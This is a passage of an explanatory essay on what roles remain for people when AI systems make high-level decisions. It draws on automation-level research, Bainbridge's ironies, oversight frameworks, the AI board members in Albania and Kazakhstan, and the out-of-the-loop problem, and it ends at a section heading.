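# What is left for people to do when AI makes most high-level decisions

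## Levels of automation, and how strategic decisions differ from cockpit tasks

Since the 1970s, much of the research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has examined situations where a machine does a job and a person remains responsible for the result. Pilots watch autopilots, for example, and control-room operators watch the computers that control a chemical plant's temperature and pressure. AI is now bringing the same arrangement to high-level decisions, which set goals, budgets, rules or strategy for an organisation or a state. An AI system can collect the figures, work out the options and recommend one, while a minister, a board or a chief executive keeps the right to decide.

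How useful that right is depends on a person's competence to judge a recommendation and their authority to change what happens. A competent person might notice, for instance, that the recommendation rests on a wrong figure or that a better option was available.

Some management writers expect people to stay in charge even when machines run everything below them. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes firms moving in stages towards an "autonomous business model", in which software senses, decides and adapts across all operations and people keep "high-level strategic oversight and governance only". The research on cockpits and industrial plants suggests that this kind of oversight is harder than it looks, but boardrooms are very different places, and some of the findings may not apply there.

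### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine does the work and a person plans, instructs, watches and steps in. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues applied the idea to unmanned undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and no computer of the time could do it alone, so the team let the computer handle only short, well-defined parts of the job.

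For example, in one laboratory system at MIT, the operator guided a robot arm through the steps of unscrewing a nut and stored them as a routine. After that, one button started the sequence. The arm gripped the nut, rotated it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the nut still held, the arm turned it again. The operator watched and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

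*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. The original table filled three pages, and most later writers use a shorter one. The seven levels below follow the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column adds what each level leaves to the person.

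| Level | The computer | The person can still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance | take every decision and action |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | follow it or do something else |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | approve or refuse |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | stop it in time |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | react afterwards |
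| 8 | informs the human only if asked | find out, by asking |
| 10 | decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | do nothing |

A person who does nothing blocks the decision at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. A minister with forty files on the desk will do nothing about most of them, so moving from approval (level 5) to veto (level 6) could change many outcomes while leaving the minister's formal powers almost the same. Level 8 demands even more of the person, who must first suspect that there is something worth asking about.

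### Four stages, and a ministry's budget

A single number can describe how automated a simple task is, but most jobs have several parts, and a machine may do one part entirely and another not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. They also warned that automating part of a job changes the work left to people.

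A finance ministry, for example, divides up the state's money once a year in four stages. In the first, it collects the departments' bids, last year's spending, tax receipts and price data. In the second, it forecasts revenue, estimates what each programme achieves and looks for overlaps. In the third, it decides who gets how much. In the fourth, it releases the money and enforces the limits.

Suppose an AI system reads every bid, makes the forecasts, scores the programmes and presents the minister with three complete budgets. The minister thinks hard and picks one. On the single ten-level scale this looks like modest automation, since the computer has only narrowed the options to a few and a human has made the final choice. A stage-by-stage rating shows that gathering and analysis are close to fully automatic, and that the minister's choice depends on them. If the system has wrongly marked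 a bid for flood defences as a duplicate of an existing programme, none of the three budgets will contain it, however carefully the minister compares them. To restore the bid, the minister would have to reopen the analysis stage, and would need some reason to do so.

Russia's finance ministry is testing AI on the early stages of this work. *От тестов к практике* ("From tests to practice"; Голубничая, 2026) describes three pilot projects, based on an account by Olga Borisova of the Russian government's Financial University. In the first, an AI agent makes the initial check of ministries' spending requests and leaves non-standard cases to a specialist. In the second, the ministry is testing models for forecasting state revenue and prefers those whose logic people can explain. In the third, AI compares bids for extra money with measures already in force, looks for duplicates and examines the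 history of earlier programmes. The ministry wants AI fully in use in its main activities by the next budget cycle. Its policy plans for 2027 to 2029 also include AI revenue forecasting, according to Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026).

None of these pilot projects lets a machine decide the allocation itself. They automate information gathering and analysis first, so a person can formally keep the final say while deciding less in practice. The rule about non-standard cases also matters, because if the agent sorts the standard requests from the others, it determines which requests a specialist sees.

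### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about what this does to people comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove as much of their work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate", and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. These remaining tasks are the hard ones, and automation has taken away the practice that would prepare operators for them.

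The argument begins with manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent some years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. The expert will find this out when something goes wrong, in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than average.

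Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and this problem is more relevant to ministries and boards. More importantly, Bainbridge held that knowledge of how a process behaves "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching does not replace practice, because without practice people have no framework for understanding the lessons. Automated plants in 1983 ran well partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills. In the budget example, an official who built budgets by hand for twenty years may sense that the AI's figure for hospitals cannot be right, but a successor who has only ever reviewed the AI's allocations has much less basis for that judgment.

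A supervisor who takes over also needs to know the current situation. Operators who controlled a plant manually used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed that time to form predictions and half-made decisions, and a supervisor who takes over suddenly has none of these. Later experiments on takeover after automation failure have tested this part of the argument in detail.

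Bainbridge thought it no easier for the person to just watch and call for help when needed. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that an organisation installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the calculation at the speed of the machine and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear by what standard the operator can accept or reject it.

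*The ironies of human factors* (2025) also argues that supervisors must be skilled in what they monitor, because otherwise they would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no new experiment. It builds its argument from other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, and some steps are better supported than others. The limit on attention rests on laboratory work that was already well established, while the claim about the next generation of operators was a forecast. The last and most practical irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which almost never need a human, may require the most spending on human training, because their operators get no practice on the job.

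### What changes when the decision is strategic

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) sorts managers' decisions into three kinds. Operational decisions are routine, short-term and structured, and draw on internal data. Tactical decisions look six to twelve months ahead and cover matters such as allocating resources. Strategic decisions set the direction of the whole organisation over a long period, under high uncertainty. A state budget is hard to classify because its calendar makes it tactical, but it settles which aims the state will pursue and which it will drop, as a strategic decision would. The paper's design assumes that strategic decisions are both the most valuable and the most demanding setting for people and AI to work together. That seems reasonable, but not all of the older problems of automation get worse as the work moves from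 operating steps to strategy.

The plainest difference is how quickly feedback arrives. An operator who opens a valve too far sees the effect within seconds or minutes. A government that cuts spending on preventive medicine may wait ten years for the result, and by then many other causes will have affected it. If knowledge grows only through use and feedback, officials will learn slowly from an AI's mistakes and may not notice them at all. Slow feedback probably never taught officials very much, so they may have less skill to lose, but starting with weak judgement hardly puts them in a better position to supervise a machine.

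Slower decisions also give people time to understand a problem before they take over. Bainbridge accepted manual shut-down as workable where a process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, and the paper's conclusion describes people without time pressure as "impressive problem solvers". A budget decision can usually wait for weeks. Having to take over suddenly, the classic emergency in cockpit research, should therefore be a much milder problem in a ministry or on a board, but the slow loss of understanding should be a worse one.

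High-level decisions also tend to lack an answer that everyone accepts as correct. A display can show an operator whether a reactor is within its safe temperature range, but it can't show the correct ratio of schools to roads. Without an agreed target, a reviewer will find it harder to catch the AI's errors or count them afterwards. However, Bainbridge's argument that monitoring is an impossible task applied to decisions that can be fully specified, which a computer makes better than a person. When the disagreement is about values, a minister can have good grounds for refusing the AI's recommendation without being better at calculation. The minister would still have trouble checking the forecasts behind the recommendation, and real budgets mix forecasts with value judgements. A claim that a programme "does not work", for example, may contain a measurement, a choice about what to measure,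 or both.

Strategic decisions also repeat far less often than cockpit tasks, which on balance should make the problems of automation worse. An airline pilot lands hundreds of times, whereas a finance minister may see three budgets through before leaving office. Each budget handed to an AI therefore takes away a large share of what the minister would have learned. It is also hard to judge how far to trust a system from three results, particularly when the consequences of the first have yet to appear. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and rarity may slightly reduce this danger because three budgets are not a long record. But a budget contains thousands of individual spending lines that do repeat, and officials who find the AI reliable on those may come to trust it on the allocation as a whole, where it has shown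 much less.

The last difference is that a high-level decision may set the goal itself. In a cockpit, somebody other than the pilot has fixed the destination, and the pilot can check the autopilot against it. Suppose the budget system recommends that the ministry judge all health spending by years of life gained per unit of money, and then recommends the allocation that scores best on that measure. The allocation will pass any check that uses the measure. The reviewer would need a standard that did not come from the same system, such as an election promise, a law or a firm idea of what the health service is for. People do not need an engineer's training to hold such a standard, so skill decay should matter less here than it does for diagnosis. The risk to authority is greater, because people who accept the AI's goals have also conceded most of the later decisions.

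### Criticism of the scales, and a recent one for commanders

Many researchers and designers now think level scales obscure as much as they explain. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) object first that the scales put everything on one dimension. In ordinary speech, autonomy means both self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom. Because a failure would have been so expensive, a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely from Earth and left some of their capabilities unused. The opposite mismatch, a machine with more freedom than ability, is more dangerous, and a one-dimensional scale can't show either one.

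The second objection is that a level describes how people and machines divide the work, but not whether either can follow what the other is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow the phrase "strong silent automation" for systems that do a great deal but give people no way to anticipate what the systems will do next. They also cite the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, which recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels altogether. The board reasoned that a mission consists of many functions that change as it proceeds, each with its own division of labour, so no single level describes the vehicle or the team.

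Bainbridge cites an early comparison in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator, so the effect of the same degree of automation depended on the setting. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions diverge from real-life observations to a "frustrating" extent.

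Much of this criticism targets a use Sheridan never intended. The Defense Science Board mainly criticized people who had turned a descriptive list into a plan for developing more autonomous machines, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that others had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The list still works well for describing approval procedures, such as whether a ministry's AI needs a signature or acts unless someone vetoes it, but the level does not predict how well the person signing will do.

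Newer schemes try to account for the person's role as well. *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated* (2026), a framework for decisions in organisations, rates the degree of automation and the amount of human judgement separately. It can therefore identify organisations that use little AI but also exercise little judgement, which a single ladder of automation levels would miss. The paper uses the term "performative minimalism" for organisations that limit their use of AI as a gesture, without real thought.

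Annett and Giordano (2026), both of the US National Defense University, propose five levels for military command in *Losing the Loop*. For each, they name the human role and the kind of engagement the level requires.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | What people must do to stay engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | decides directly | interpret and check the outputs |
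| 2, advisory | ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | holds primary authority, with structured reliance on AI | question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3, supervisory | carries out limited tasks, adjusts within set bounds | oversees and can intervene | intervene at fixed points, with enforced reviews |
| 4, conditional | selects and acts within a defined set of missions | designs and authorises beforehand | build in ethical limits and accountability |
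| 5, high autonomy | directs itself across complex environments | strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | test before deployment and limit use by doctrine |

Level 2 is closest to the case of the minister with three budgets. The commander still holds primary authority, but the system's ranking has begun to shape how the commander sees the problem before any deliberation starts. Annett and Giordano write that intelligence and surveillance tools have already narrowed the options in this way before human review. They offer no figures for this, and their essay is a proposal rather than a study. Their scale still ranks systems from 1 to 5, so some of the objections to Sheridan and Verplank's scale also apply to it. But they improve on the older scale by locating the danger in weakening human engagement rather than in autonomy itself, and by asking at every level for something an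 outsider could check, such as whether a review took place.

### Competence and authority

Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe authority. At level 5, a person has the same right to refuse whether they have thirty years of experience or none. Bainbridge's argument is mainly about competence, since operators who have the right to take over from the machine may no longer know how.

Some companies already make a similar distinction for AI agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, grades what an agent can do separately from what the company permits it to do. The people around the agent need to be assessed in the same way. In the finance ministry, an analyst may spot the missing flood defences a day after the deadline for objections. More training would not help, because the analyst has the competence but lacks the authority. The minister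 may be free to reject any budget but have no way to tell a sound one from a bad one. Independent advice might help with that, but a stronger veto would not.

Each weakness can lead to the other. People who cannot judge a recommendation have little reason to use their veto, and if their objections never change anything, they have little reason to keep their knowledge up to date. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators had kept both their knowledge and their ability to act on it, somewhat against the rules. Managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control.

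## The roles that remain, and what each one requires

Being in charge of an AI-driven decision can mean at least six jobs. A minister or a board may set the goals and limits that the system works within, approve or veto what it recommends, watch for cases that need a person, audit decisions afterwards, hear appeals from people who object, or answer in public for the result. These are residual roles, the functions people keep after AI takes over most of the decision. An organisation may keep all six, or it may only answer in public for the result.

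Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer how to do it, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Most of the remaining roles correspond to one or more of these functions. Setting goals and limits combines planning and teaching. For example, a finance minister decides to shorten hospital waiting times without borrowing more than a set limit, and officials turn that decision into instructions for the budget system. Watching for exceptions is monitoring, a veto is one way of intervening, and an audit is a way of learning.

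Sheridan's supervisor has no role comparable to hearing appeals or answering to the public, because a chemical reactor cannot object to how it is run and its operator is not elected. A budget binds people who had no part in making it, so some office has to hear their objections and someone has to defend the budget in parliament. Sheridan's supervisor could also be a single person who used what they had learned to plan the next run. In a ministry, different people do these jobs, so an auditor may find an error and the minister may never read the report.

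### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and the system to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. These two are close to the authority and competence discussed above. The third is self-control, which a person who is exhausted or drunk may lack, and the fourth is fitting intentions, which include a willingness to make the effort the job takes.

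An overseer who falls short on any one of the four requirements fails. A minister may have full authority to reject a budget, an excellent briefing and good motives, but still be a poor overseer when exhausted by thirty hours of coalition talks. How much knowledge or power the job requires depends on the setting, so the same person could be effective in one role but not in another.

Time affects at least two of these conditions, though it is not a separate one. In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the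 kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. That is sensible, but it requires knowing where the AI is weak. The workshops were small and grading is very different from state budgeting, but a minister with thousands of spending lines has the same problem on a larger scale.

The table below applies these conditions to the six roles.

| Role | Information | Skill | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
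| Setting goals and limits | what people want, and what each goal would cost | weighing values and writing limits without loopholes | weeks or months before the system starts | to bind the system and revise its goals later |
| Approving or vetoing | the evidence, and the options the system left out | telling a sound proposal from a bad one | hours or days, before the decision takes effect | to refuse, with a workable fallback |
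| Watching for exceptions | current signals, some from outside the system | knowing what normal looks like | constant attention, with enough warning to act | to halt the system or take over |
| Auditing afterwards | full records, and results from an independent source | sampling and investigation | weeks or months, once results exist | to open the files and force a correction |
| Hearing appeals | the reasons for the decision, and the objector's evidence | judging between two accounts | enough for each case, before the harm is permanent | to reverse the decision |
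| Answering publicly | what happened and why | explaining and defending a choice | as long as the consequences last | to have prevented the result |

A veto needs a fallback because rejecting every proposal can do more harm than accepting a mediocre one. If rejecting all three of the AI's budgets leaves the state with no budget on 1 January, the minister will pick one of them. If last year's budget rolled forward automatically instead, the minister could use the veto without being given any new legal right.

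Self-control and intentions also matter differently from role to role. A person who watches a screen for exceptions is most likely to fail because of fatigue. An auditor can rest and continue the next day, but is more likely to have the wrong intentions, such as wanting a system to look good after helping to choose it. People who must answer for a decision in public have a motive to check it carefully beforehand, but also a motive to keep quiet about its faults afterwards.

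### Dividing oversight among several people

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe a single overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on them to describe an arrangement in which no one person has to do everything. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, such as a radiologist rewriting an AI's report on a scan. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs together, which may lead to retraining the system or reorganising the work around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts. An overseer who finds a problem that their own layer can't resolve can pass it to another.

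The framework also breaks monitoring and intervening into smaller steps. To monitor well, people must have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. When the budget system wrongly drops the flood defences as a duplicate, monitoring fails at the first step because the minister doesn't have the information. To intervene, people need the capability (permission, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation) and a feasible intervention. Feasibility depends on effort, delay and damage to reputation, so it covers the case where a veto is useless because there is no fallback.

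Approval, watching and auditing fit into the three layers fairly easily, but goal-setting doesn't, because the framework starts from a task whose goals somebody has already set. Appeals and public answerability have no clear place in it either. Starting from fixed goals makes sense in the four areas where Gaube and colleagues tried out their template (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis), but choosing goals is a large part of a cabinet's work.

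When several people share oversight, each may rely on the others. Filling in the template for the hiring case revealed this risk between the two designated overseers. That was useful, but it shows only that the template can expose a gap on paper. The framework defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the four trials did not measure harm.

### Which roles survive a large gap in ability

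Suppose the budget system becomes far better at forecasting and analysis than anyone in the ministry. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. A person may take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A large gap in ability makes all three harder, but it harms some roles more than others. There is little direct evidence for what follows, which is reasoned from the conditions above.

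Watching for exceptions is probably the first of these roles to disappear. The watcher has to notice that something is abnormal while the system is running, at the system's speed and often from signals the system supplies. An alarm tied to an outside measure, such as a limit on total payments in a day, would still work, but it would catch only the problems that somebody foresaw.

The next role to go is approving plans on their merits. When an AI decides much better than its supervisor, the supervisor cannot tell whether its plan is good, for the reason Bainbridge gave. The supervisor can still enforce limits and values. Checking that a budget stays below the borrowing ceiling takes only simple arithmetic, and a minister can refuse to close rural hospitals without understanding the forecast behind the recommendation.

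Auditors remain effective for longer because they have time and can eventually see results. They can take one claim, such as last year's spending on flood defences, and trace it to invoices that the AI did not produce. Such an audit can show that a figure was false or that the system broke a rule, but it will rarely show that a much better strategy was available. Where the results take ten years to arrive, the audit comes too late to affect the decision.

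Appeals should still work fairly well, because the objector knows things the reviewer doesn't. The department that asked for the flood defences knows that they don't duplicate an existing programme. The reviewer only has to decide whether the two projects are the same, not produce a better budget. But the department must first find out that the system rejected its bid and why, and a very capable AI may defend the rejection better than the department can challenge it.

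People keep part of the role of setting goals, since better calculation does not settle questions of value. But to choose sensibly between goals, they need to know what each would lead to, and perhaps only the AI can work that out. Setting limits depends less on the AI. For example, people can ban the sale of public land without needing a forecast.

However wide the gap between people and AI, the duty to answer in public can remain, at least on paper, because a minister can always resign. It may not do any good, though. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If officials react the same way, making them answer for decisions they could not have changed will give them little reason to look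 more closely. In the view of Gaube and colleagues, the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that people carry responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

### AI systems with seats in cabinets and boards

A few governments have given AI systems titles that suggest the systems have taken over high-level decisions, but as of late 2026 the best-known cases involve much less delegation than that.

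Albania calls its AI system Diella its minister for public procurement. On 17 November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, 24 ore reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of centralised procurement"). At the presentation, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that technology would support every step of the process but humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's government account of the event, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement").

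Rama still has extensive plans for Diella. It is to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It is also to oversee how technical specifications are drafted, spending limits calculated and bids evaluated. Most of this has yet to happen. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system and that Diella was "being prepared" for its role. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had earlier spoken of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* ("Artificial intelligence in public procurement"). An Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* ("Funds will be traced from tender to fiscalisation"), instead puts the start within the autumn,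 but Rama's remarks in November fit the later date better.

Officials can overrule Diella in the sense that they are supposed to make the decisions. The earlier work will be harder to control, because whoever writes the specification for a bridge can often determine which firms are able to bid for it. The people who build the system also need oversight for the same reason. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a report relayed by 24 ore from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

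Kazakhstan has gone further on paper. Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, rail and power companies, announced a "digital independent member" of its board in *First in the Region* (2025). The system, SKAI, analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). It first took part in a meeting in October 2025, which the prime minister chaired, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

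In its announcement, the fund did not explain how it counts SKAI's vote or who may set it aside. SKAI's voting power seems modest. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists seven people, then SKAI. If those eight make up the board and have equal votes, SKAI can turn a four-to-three result into a tie, but it can never give the losing side a majority. The government, the fund's sole shareholder, also reserves certain questions for itself.

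People outside the boardroom can replace the fund's management and redesign the institution, whatever the AI's voting rights, as events in late 2026 showed. On 11 November the authorities detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's place on the board a "quantum leap", on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December President Tokayev described the fund as a symbol of economic inefficiency and ordered reform proposals within a month, and a new chief executive took over the same day, as Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. These events don't show whether SKAI gave good advice.

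SKAI may gain more influence outside board votes. Before his detention, Zhakupov said the fund was developing it into an AI system for the whole group of companies, with a central data platform, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. Directors can still argue after losing a vote, but they may have no basis for disagreement if they all get their figures from the same system.

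The United Arab Emirates gave its AI a more modest title, advisory member of the cabinet. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would take that role from January 2026. Ministers can overrule an adviser by ignoring it, so the system's influence depends on how often they do.

### People choose what to build, and the agent chooses how

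We can learn little from these titles about who makes which decisions in daily work. The best measurements come from software, where people now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

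On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude typically took around ten actions per instruction. It worked for longer between instructions when people handed over the planning. Where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight where people kept control of execution.

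The study also suggests how much expertise people need to set goals. The classifier rated how well each person understood the task, rather than whether they were a programmer. By the strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct an agent fairly well, which is encouraging for ministers, who are seldom the leading experts in their field.

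The 70% is not a reliable forecast for government cabinets. Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and its classifiers used only transcripts, with no record of what happened to the code afterwards. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which people presumably decide less along the way. More importantly, success meant that people got what they had set out to get, so a board that asked for a foolish merger and received a flawless plan for it would count as a success. Programmers can also test the code within minutes and correct their instructions, which people who set strategy can rarely do.

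The line between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it is also blurry at the top of an organisation. If a government decides to cut emissions and leaves the method to an AI, the choice between a carbon tax and a ban on petrol cars looks like execution, even though voters see it as the main political question. To keep control of what gets done, high-level decision-makers would also have to make many of the decisions about how to do it.

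### When an AI strategist needs little formal authority

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, asks what would follow if an AI set strategy. The paper adapts Eric van den Steen's theory, which defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides an organisation's other choices. In the model, a project consists of several decisions, each with its own manager. The project earns more when individual decisions are right, and still more when they fit together, as a luxury brand fits with small-batch production. The strategist investigates one decision and announces a preferred choice.

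The announcement can take effect through control or influence. With control, the strategist has formal authority and imposes the choice. With influence, the manager keeps the right to decide and follows the recommendation with some probability, which Gans calls agreement.

Leave aside, for now, how well the decisions fit together. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *m* the chance that the manager is right, and *r* the probability that the manager follows the AI. The chance of a correct decision is then:

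- with control: *a*
- with influence: *ra* + (1 − *r*)*m*
- extra benefit of control: (1 − *r*)(*a* − *m*)

Giving an AI formal control over decisions helps most when people don't believe its advice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 70%. If the AI only advises and the manager follows it in 60% of cases, decisions are correct 82% of the time, and giving the AI control adds eight percentage points. If the manager follows it in 95% of cases, control adds only one point.

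Control is also valuable because it can make decisions fit together. In one of Gans's examples, a retail chain has to choose its markets and its store format. A strategist who knows less about stores than the store manager can still improve the result by making the format suit the market. Agreement between them reduces this benefit too, because a manager who follows the strategist's advice will choose a suitable format without being ordered to.

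Gans then assumes that more data make an AI both more accurate and more convincing. With very little data, the AI's judgement is poor, so giving it formal control would add little. With abundant data, managers accept its advice anyway. Formal control adds most in between, when the AI has become good but people still doubt it. Gans suggests giving the AI formal control under human oversight in that middle range. Where data are rich, the AI would influence decisions through its advice, and people would keep formal control "for accountability". Where decisions depend mostly on judgement, a human strategist would lead and the AI would advise.

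A worked example compares a manufacturer's supply chain, which has plenty of data, with its entry into a new market, which has little. On the supply chain, managers follow the AI 85% of the time and a human strategist 70%, so the human may need formal authority more. On the new market, they follow the AI only 40% of the time and the human 80%, so the AI needs it more. The example uses 0.16 for one term in the human strategist's benefit of control in the new market, but the correct figure is 0.32. The conclusion stands because the AI's term is still larger, at 0.46.

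The general result, that control always loses value as agreement rises, has a more serious weakness. In the full formula, Gans values a recommendation that the manager follows using the manager's confidence rather than the AI's. As a result, when the manager would also put getting the decision right ahead of fitting in with others, only the benefit from coordination shrinks as agreement rises, while the benefit from the AI's better judgement stays the same. The simple version above avoids this problem. Gans also calls the model's dichotomy between data-driven machines and intuitive people a caricature, and says it in a sense lacks foundation. An AI that was also convincing on matters of judgement would need little formal authority anywhere.

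A firm can have its managers approve every decision and still get almost the same decisions as if the AI had full control. This is close to the distinction economists draw between formal and real authority. Agreement in the model measures how often managers follow the AI, whether or not they should. Suppose that in some new situation the AI is right only half the time, while a manager would still be right 70% of the time. If the manager follows the AI out of habit in 95% of cases, the firm decides correctly 51% of the time, one percentage point better than if the AI had full control.

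## Losing track of what the system is doing

Gans's manager is right 70% of the time, however often the AI decides. Real managers may not stay that good. People judge well partly because they have been following events, and a person who has only been accepting recommendations may know little about what they were based on. In what is called the out-of-the-loop problem, people perform poorly when they take over from an automated system because they have lost track of what it was doing. This can happen in an afternoon to someone whose skills are intact, whereas skills take months or years to fade.

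### How people lose the picture

The finance ministry's budget system reads the departments' bids, selects what to pass on to officials and explains what the figures mean. When officials read the bids themselves, they learned which departments were short of money, which were exaggerating and what might go wrong next year. Reading the system's summary is quicker, but it leaves them without their own understanding of the budget to check it against. If a town floods in the week of the budget vote, they have to develop that understanding before they can decide what to change.

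These officials lack situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the usual definition, which has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An official may notice that the budget contains no new flood defences but not understand that no other programme protects the town. Another may understand this but not foresee that emergency repairs will use up next year's reserve. Each level builds on the one below, so a fact that never reaches an official will also be missing from their forecast.

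In a presentation in 2000, Endsley split the problem into two parts: detecting that the system has failed, and then working out what state everything is in. One example was an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have wanted a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set one of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. If so, the autopilot worked properly and the crew misunderstood what they had told it to do. A cabinet could make a similar mistake if it asked for shorter hospital waits and got a plan that cut the average wait by treating the quickest cases first.

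Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed and people had to decide without it, those with poor situation awareness took longer. Awareness suffered less when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it.

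The penalty they reported was slower decisions, which would trouble a minister much less than a pilot. Their explanation is more worrying for a ministry, because if people lose awareness when they stop working on the problem themselves, even a minister who reads every page of the briefing attentively may have a poor grasp of the budget.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an "automation conundrum": the more tasks a system takes on and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. One reason is that people automate a job so they can do something else. A minister who saves two weeks by automating the budget will probably spend them on the next crisis.

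### Eighteen experiments on automation that fails

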